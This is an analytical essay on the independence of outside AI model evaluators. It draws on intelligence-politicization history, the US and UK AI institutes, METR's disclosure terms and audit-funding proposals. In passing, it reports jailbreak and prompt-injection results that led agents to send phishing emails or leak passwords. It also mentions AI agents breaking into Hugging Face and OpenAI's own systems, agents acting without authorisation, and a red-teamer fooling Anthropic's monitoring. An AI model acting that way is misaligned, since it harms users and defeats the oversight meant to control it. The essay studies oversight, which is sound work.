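The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says its members engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The developer judges which times and depths those are. The forum wants assessors to have independent judgment, and some use their own methods, but they can examine a model only if its developer gives them access.

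General Westmoreland's command in Vietnam was in a similar position in 1967. It kept the enemy count that people used to judge its success.

This difference from ordinary intelligence work probably makes politicization more likely than any other does, especially the soft kind. An evaluator who wants to test a company's next model has a reason to be gentle about the current one. The company can also pick an assessor it expects to be agreeable, much as a president can pick an agreeable intelligence chief.

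The effect on irrelevance is mixed. A company that has arranged a test will probably read the result. But Marrin argued that intelligence has little influence when decision-makers have already made their own assessment, and an AI company has usually made one. Its staff know the model better than outside evaluators do, so they can treat an outside report as redundant or ill-informed. Ministers mostly can't judge a model for themselves, so if Marrin is right, evaluators should have more influence with governments than with the companies they test. However, governments seldom decide whether to release a model.

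Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that require examining the model's internals, with extensive access to models and facilities. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff for this. Under public oversight, private firms would audit governance and security and run tests that need only a model's answers. This would make evaluators less dependent on companies, but more of them would work for politicians.

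### When evaluators can publish

The Energy Department specialists who doubted the CIA's view of Iraq's aluminium tubes could not publish a correction when officials repeated that view in public. An AI evaluator can sometimes publish one, if its agreement with the company allows it. Publishing makes evaluators less likely to be irrelevant, because a warning that executives ignore can still reach legislators, customers and other researchers. Arnold and Llerena note that after the Hugging Face break-in, many of the most useful questions came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

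Publication has a less certain effect on politicization. More readers might notice a slanted report, which was Gates's argument for sending CIA papers to Congress. But Rovner found that leaders put pressure on analysts when they had an audience to persuade, and a published evaluation has an audience. A company may care much more about one adjective in a public report than about a blunt private memo.

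The company may also write the version that most people read. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It does not require them to publish the evaluators' own reports. A summary can omit doubts, as the CIA's public white paper on Iraq did. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

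The official channels are nearly as closed as those in intelligence. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's annual report, due from January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not learn which company had an incident. Experts on the EU panel sign confidentiality declarations.

### Commercial pressure

The officials who pressured analysts usually wanted support for a policy. An AI company also has revenue at stake, and a rival may release first if it waits. A company that has promised investors a launch is in much the same position as the publicly committed leaders in Rovner's model. But companies have reason to want a reassuring answer even before they promise anything, because every delay costs money. This suggests that commercial pressure is steadier than political pressure and makes politicization more likely. Government institutes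 may face both kinds of pressure if ministers want AI companies to invest in their country.

Reassuring findings are not always in a company's commercial interest. A company that releases a dangerous model risks lawsuits and lost customers, while a finding that a model is very good at hacking may impress some buyers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in. This shows that a company can change its position on warning rules after an accident, but not whether it would welcome the next warning.

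How those who warn are paid also matters. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running the office that receives their reports. Because the state sets each company's share, a company cannot punish the office by withholding its fee, as it could with an evaluator it had hired.

### Releases that outpace assessments

If a company replaced its main model every eight weeks and an outside team needed ten weeks for a thorough assessment (the figures are invented), every report would describe a model the company had already replaced. The findings might still apply to the successor, but they would come too late for the decision they were meant to inform. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time, and that reviews of a company's safety reasoning work best when reviewers aren't rushed.

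Unlike a government facing an enemy attack, an AI company sets its own release dates. Israel could not delay Egypt's attack until Aman, its military intelligence directorate, had finished its review. Because a company can delay a release, it is at least partly responsible when an assessment comes too late to matter.

A short timetable can also bias the result without anyone asking for a change. Testers with three days will find fewer dangerous abilities than testers with three months, and a company may present the lack of findings as evidence of safety. The forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common flaws in safety arguments. Israel's leaders made the same mistake in 1973, when they took comfort from listening devices that were mostly switched off.

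Arnold and Llerena report that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, prefers reports at regular intervals because they remove the incentive to rush an assessment before each launch. Regular reports would also cover dangers that arise before a launch. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so an assessment timed for its release would have come after the damage. The quarterly summaries that California and New York require partly serve these purposes, but they cover only the assessments a company chooses to make. Arnold and Llerena warn that without minimum standards, a company has an incentive to make fewer or less rigorous assessments.

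## What happens when a government's AI evaluator moves closer to its leaders?

Ministers, unlike companies, can deprive a government institute of funding. The American institute is the best place to look for the effects of moving closer to leaders, because the White House took a growing part in running it in 2026. The institute has a budget of $10 million a year, has been renamed twice, and has no power to demand a model from anyone.

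### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

The institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. According to NIST, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

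The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, lists its current duties. Its staff lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons. They also compare American systems with those of adversaries, resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Unlike Kent's estimators, they have an industry to promote. They can do so and still measure its products honestly, but a bad result for an American model makes the promotion harder.

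### What CAISI reported about DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its best-known report, about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI staff tested three DeepSeek models and four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

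The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. The gap in security was wider. CAISI ran the models as agents and inserted malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In simulations, some of them sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

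From those findings, CAISI judged that the shortcomings might endanger developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick went further in the same press release, saying that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", which is close to a recommendation to buy American.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Hartford called the report "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation" and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data in DeepSeek's models.

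The criticism of CAISI's choice of subject is fair. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, so the administration chose whose faults the public would read about. The absence of a backdoor is a weaker objection, because an agent can be easy to hijack even if nobody planted anything. CAISI's headline claim that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones deserved more criticism than it got. It relied on a single American model, which cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

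A later report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, offers a partial check on whether CAISI was skewing its results. It found DeepSeek's new model cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks, whereas a biased evaluator would probably have kept finding Chinese models expensive. The report's main finding was still unfavourable to DeepSeek, since CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

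To measure that lag, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing and treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. It reports them on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

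DeepSeek's own figures had put its model level with American models only two months old. A selection of CAISI's scores shows that part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
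| PortBench (software, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, partly non-public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 roughly matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in the first three rows but falls well behind in the others, which DeepSeek's technical report had left out. A developer may pick tests on which its model does well, and questions from public tests can leak into training data. To avoid picking tests selectively itself, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

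These are good habits, and better than most intelligence agencies can show in public. But CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so outsiders can't rerun it. Readers have to trust the evaluator on results like that, so it matters a good deal whom the evaluator works for.

### April to November 2026

In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the next director resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST has also been acting director since. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

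On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a large part of AI testing to other officials. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. A model that crosses a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

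The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, because they don't depend on the developers for money. The centres would be less independent of the government, because they already work for the agencies whose standard they would be checking.

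A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources and listed Cairncross among those who gave the instruction. The instruction came as concern grew that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government's own use. Some officials complained that the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

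Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for showing businesses the dangers of Chinese models. He wanted the reports published partly because they had served American policy well.

The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released on 17 July, found a Chinese model's safeguards mixed but called it probably the most capable open-weight model available when it came out. Six days later the centre released a joint report with Britain on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and it has since assessed a third, GLM-5.3. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*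 (2026), of 24 November, it also asks for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

So the centre kept publishing about method and about Chinese companies. The written findings on Kimi K3 refer to the strongest American models only as a group, whereas in May CAISI had named GPT-5.5 and published its scores. (The GLM-5.2 report still named some older American models.) It is hard to say how many reports on American models the June instruction stopped, because most of the evaluations of named models that CAISI published in the year before the instruction were also of Chinese models.

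CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed that the testing framework the order called for was ready by its deadline. The official gave no details of its contents. Companies were to discuss it at the White House the next day, which gave them a chance to learn about the standard that the public lacked. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adds that the tests measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that companies can decline to take part.

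In October the White House moved to bring the centre's leaders closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three unnamed senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named, that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

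The arrangement is harder to check because it is informal. A statute or a published order would set out who may ask the centre for what, and a formal request leaves a document. The best evidence of pressure in Vietnam was in written records, and people who take instructions in conversation leave far fewer of them.

### The intelligence chief as AI coordinator

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The same month, he made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". Reuters describes the task as coordinating government efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI.

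There is a reasonable case for giving this to an intelligence chief. The director sees secret reporting on how other states use AI, can take a warning to the president, and has some standing to settle disputes like the one between the Commerce Department and the White House.

But the director must also supply intelligence free of political considerations, as the 2004 law requires, and keeping America ahead is a policy. Lowenthal's membrane was supposed to keep analysts out of policymaking, yet the president has given the head of the analysts a policy job. If testers concluded that an American model was too dangerous to release before a Chinese rival caught up, Clayton would have to weigh that warning against the goal Trump set him. Nothing suggests that he has faced such a case, let alone handled one badly. But his office's recent history, which includes Gabbard's dismissal of two senior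 analysts after an unwelcome assessment, is unlikely to reassure the testers.

Under the reported plan, the centre's leaders answer to Kratsios and Cairncross, not to Clayton, while NIST's head remains acting director and Lutnick is still the responsible cabinet secretary. Because CAISSI is a Commerce Department unit, the intelligence agencies' objectivity rules and ombudsmen, which proved weak in 2025, don't cover it.

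### Has closeness helped, and has anyone altered a finding?

The Associated Press reports two views of the move. Some people think that working nearer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Gates made much the same argument about intelligence analysts, and being ignored would harm a unit of this size. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that the hope had been for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

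The hopeful reading has some support. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents act in ways nobody authorised. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The centre has therefore not been pushed aside altogether, and Reuters notes that it has a role in the framework for testing models before release.

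Moving closer to leaders had not brought the centre more money by November, when its budget was still $10 million and the director's post was still unfilled. About two months after Kratsios and Cairncross were invited to help run the centre, the June order gave the new cyber benchmarks to others, and officials, including Cairncross, told the centre to stop its public reports. Perhaps the centre would have fared worse without Kratsios and Cairncross, but the first half-year is poor evidence that closeness wins a better hearing for those who warn.

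Nobody has shown that an official altered one of the centre's findings. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press described a reporting line, and the critics discussed its possible effects. Some of the published reports include results a political editor would have been tempted to cut, such as DeepSeek V4's lower cost and GLM-5.2's relatively good resistance to hijacking. But these reports appeared before the October plan, so they are little evidence of what happens under it.

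If the Journal's account is right, officials did mute the centre in June. They had a respectable reason, since a detailed public account of what a model can attack might help an attacker. But that reason doesn't fit what happened in July, when the centre described Kimi K3's hacking abilities at some length just before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to let anyone download the model. Officials may have thought the stronger American models more sensitive. They may also have been happy for the public to read about Chinese weaknesses. Either motive would produce the same publications, and a reader who saw only those would get a lopsided picture even if every number was correct.

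Rovner's case for keeping secret intelligence out of public debate suggests one argument for the pause. Officials have less cause to tamper with a finding about an American model if it stays private, because it can't be used to persuade the public. This protection works only if the centre publishes no findings about any company, and it was still publishing about Chinese ones.

The most practical check would be to compare the centre's results with someone else's tests of the same models. Britain has an institute that could supply those tests.

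### The British institute

The UK's institute grew out of the British government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

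It is therefore no further from its government's leaders than CAISSI was before 2026. It sits in a ministry, answers to a minister and has no statute protecting it, so separation from politicians doesn't explain its good record. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it succeeded because it had early political will, freedom to operate, money and talented staff. As a founder, he has an interest in saying so, but money and staff are at least visible differences from the American centre. Another, less flattering reason may be that most of the models it tests are American, so a bad result seldom embarrasses a British minister, although ministers do want the companies' investment.

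CEPA reports that the institute has evaluated more than 30 leading models and found major safety gaps in every one. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let it test models before release. The institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. CAISI used Inspect in its tests of DeepSeek V4, so the British institute has also influenced how other governments test models.

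The two institutes' joint report of 23 July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a good example of their published work. The testers asked Kimi K3 to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. They added that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which helps readers judge how far the finding applies.

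It is less clear whether any of this has changed a decision. CEPA's strongest example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. CEPA says that before the release the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed in time. If so, the institute had more effect on a product than many intelligence estimates have had on a policy. CEPA doesn't say whether OpenAI's own testers had found some of the same vulnerabilities, or whether OpenAI would have delayed the model if the fixes had taken longer. The article is also an opinion piece by a Google policy fellow, and the institute tests Google's models.

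The Mythos case is better known but weaker evidence. Anthropic had already decided that the model was too dangerous for general release when it gave the institute access. Within a week, the institute published a warning that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The warning confirmed Anthropic's decision and alerted other governments to the coming risk. Anthropic released a public version with more safeguards in June 2026, but no account links particular safeguards to the institute's findings.

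The institute cannot impose a decision on a company or on its own government, and it does not certify models as safe. When its work has an effect, it is likely that a company fixes a problem before a launch, and outsiders learn about the fix only if the company or the institute tells them.

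## What do outside evaluators give up for access?

The British institute can test unreleased models because the companies allow it, and private evaluators depend on the same goodwill. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who sees a model and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators could test only products that anyone can buy, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the conditions of a test, or whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. They also think evaluators may feel pressure to protect their access to a developer's next model. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, so they may have felt this pressure themselves.

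Contracts with developers often limit what evaluators can disclose about their work. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, described its terms unusually candidly in two 2026 assessments.

### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that companies use internally could escape the companies' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot.

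1. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It also told METR how its staff used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could have facts removed or made anonymous.
4. Until it had approved any of those facts for publication, a company could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.
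5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. This was a notice, not a request for permission, although METR made minor edits in response to comments.

No company could veto the public text. This was a gain for METR, which had previously needed company approval for some of its reports. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

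A company's right to withdraw in secret weakens that gain. It could apparently read its private report, dislike it and withdraw, and the public would never learn that it had taken part. Nothing suggests that a fifth company did this. But if companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, reports produced this way will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in them is true.

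### What METR says it held back

METR disclosed that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that this affected the pilot. This reliance was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it led METR to set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR told readers about a specific redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim.

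Some of this resembles soft politicization, which means toning down judgments to keep access. The high bar for redactions comes closest, since METR gave way partly to protect its relationships. But METR kept its judgments and gave up only supporting facts.

The unflattering claims are harder to classify. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote that METR had dropped them "to preserve working relationships", but METR said it did so because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims. METR doesn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. If it didn't, the report would favour the companies even though each cut was reasonable, just as uneven review can skew a set of intelligence papers without anyone changing their wording.

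Unlike Richard Helms, the CIA director who gave way over the enemy count in 1967, METR told its readers about the pressure. They can allow for it, though they can't tell how much to allow. METR also says it stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies.

Access also produced findings that no outsider could have made. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR published this and named Anthropic. But a member of Anthropic's staff had started the project, so it is weaker evidence of what happens to bad news the company did not ask for.

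The donors' report is also less guarded than the public one. It says that METR's work was broad and deep enough to allow a conclusion "without the caveats needed by previous projects", and it doesn't mention the silent exit or the high bar for redactions. Donors are a second audience for a non-profit evaluator, and they may value access as much as the evaluator does.

These concessions mainly disadvantage people outside the companies. Each company received a private report about itself. A government official deciding which of the four to inspect first would have learned very little, because METR had deliberately made the companies hard to compare.

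### Six days at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out terms that differed from those of the earlier report.

| | Report of May 2026 | Investigation of August 2026 |
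|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents used inside four companies | One incident at OpenAI |
| Material | Internal models, and facts the companies supplied | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, but no use of the main model involved |
| Redactions | Companies could remove any non-public fact | OpenAI could remove any non-public fact except the general scope and terms of the work |
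| Changes after company comments | Minor edits for accuracy or to add information | Corrections, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

METR had deeper access in August but less control over the text it published. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI let it quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. Its private report to OpenAI had quoted more than a hundred.

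OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. One, which OpenAI asked to add, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. It was a sensible question, but a "yes" would also move some of the blame away from the company's models. The agreement excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. A regulator would want answers to most of these. OpenAI also chose the period covered, which ended before its agents had finished compromising its own systems.

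Within those limits, METR asked for more data and checked how complete it was. It had planned a two-day visit and at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back and supplied more than four times as many. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether it had the transcripts of the agents that sent them. From this it estimated that its collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on their message board. In this case, complaining about access brought more of it, which is some evidence against the assumption that evaluators always lose access when they criticise a company.

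The tools also limited METR's independence. Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents on the message board had also been running on. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the analysis. It warned that its AI assistants had made errors, some of which it had not caught for some time, and that their biases had probably affected its impressions. It reported no sign that Sol had covered for other copies of itself.

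METR again disclosed that relationships had affected its choices. This time it also said it had worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this had influenced its judgment calls about drafting and redactions. This motive is more public-spirited than keeping one's own access, since it protects other evaluators too, but it could affect the published text in the same way.

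A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticized only OpenAI, for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If companies would not offer this, the reader thought the law should require it for incidents above a certain severity.

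### Producing facts, and drawing conclusions from private ones

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood thinks people lump several activities together as third-party assessment. One distinction is between generating facts and analysing evidence. An evaluator generates a fact by testing whether a model can hack a network, and analyses evidence by judging whether the argument in a company's risk report holds up. In the intelligence terms used above, the first activity supplies findings and the second supplies judgments.

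Shlegeris puts METR's Frontier Risk Report under both headings, but doubts that any organisation should do both kinds of work, because they need different skills. He also expects that by the time the risks are serious, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts, and companies will report the rest. Evaluators would then need documents and honest answers more than time with a model. They would depend on the company to let them see the facts and to report most of them truthfully.

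An evaluator can publish the evidence behind a conclusion, or only a conclusion drawn from private evidence. Shlegeris calls the second practice "evidence-laundering", a provisional term that he doesn't mean as an insult, and applies it when a conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. If METR writes that a monitor missed a certain attack, readers must trust it not to lie, but they learn the fact. They get only METR's opinion if it writes that private facts show the monitoring to be adequate. Intelligence agencies also practice evidence-laundering in this sense whenever they publish a judgment and withhold the sources.

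By this test, the Frontier Risk Report contains only a little laundering, mostly facts given without naming the company they came from. This is consistent with METR's statement that no unmentioned redaction was important to its conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

Companies will share more with an evaluator who keeps their secrets. But outsiders then can't compare the evaluator's judgment with the evidence, so they lose most of their ability to notice when it is slanted. Readers of the CIA's public white paper on Iraq had the same difficulty with its claims about the aluminium tubes.

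An evaluator who relies only on public evidence doesn't need anyone's permission, but has to decide what to assume about companies that disclose little. Suppose five companies deserve 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10 for security, and the evaluator gives a 5 to any company that refuses to share its records. The two worst companies can raise their scores to 5 by refusing, which lifts the average from 5 to 6.2 although no company has become more secure. If the evaluator gives refusers the lowest mark instead, nearly every company has a reason to share, but a secure company that keeps quiet to protect its secrets gets a score its own staff know is wrong. Shlegeris gives a real example from AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies. It initially scored Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

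*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. This is more honest than either of the invented scores. But it works only if the reader treats the finding as a reason to hold back, and a company deciding on its own release may not.

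### The record of auditors whom their clients pay

One of Shlegeris's readers compared the evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but said Redwood mostly avoided it because it could survive without official relationships with developers.

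Enron shows that a client's money can corrupt an auditor, but not how often this happens. Like the famous intelligence failures, the case was investigated because of the disaster that followed. Credit rating agencies allow a broader comparison, because some charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

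The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to submit yearly pollution audits (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under the existing rules, a plant that skipped its audit could lose its water and electricity, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could ban auditors who cheated. But the plants chose their auditors and often paid them less than an honest audit would have cost.

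The resulting audit reports were largely false. Auditors repeatedly recorded readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent, according to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues.

At half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, sent a second team to repeat a sample of their measurements and, in the second year, tied their pay to their accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups of plants and reported more truthfully in the reformed group, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The reformed plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected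 the regulator to learn the truth.

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the central pool alone. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Would a common fund help?

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest a contribution of 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate assessors who work with a single company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

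The Gujarat results support taking the choice of auditor away from the client. But a fund would do little about the pressure METR described, because METR already accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded by donations, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the EU's AI Office. The companies influence METR through their control of access, which a fund can't buy if a developer refuses. A fund could still pay for the computing credits that METR now receives free, and it would help commercial evaluators that depend on fees.

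Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, provide the initial funding. Assessors would no longer need to please any single company, though they might still worry about annoying the whole industry. In Gujarat, a public regulator backed the scheme, and plants could not refuse their assigned auditor.

Brundage and colleagues are also wary of audits that the audited company pays for. They think it is worth considering payment by regulators or by insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk, but find too little evidence to recommend any model of payment.

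The repeat measurements would be harder to copy than the fund. A second team can sample the same pollutant at a factory chimney within a couple of weeks, and a second team of AI evaluators can rerun a hacking test on the same model. Repeating the work therefore suits evaluators who generate facts. It works less well for judgments about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because two competent evaluators may disagree and a later measurement may not settle the question. There are also few evaluators to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models.

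### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with this requirement. A company that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

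The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* removes two of the weaknesses in METR's pilot. A company cannot quietly drop out, because it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. But the act entitles even the state's attorney general only to a redacted report.

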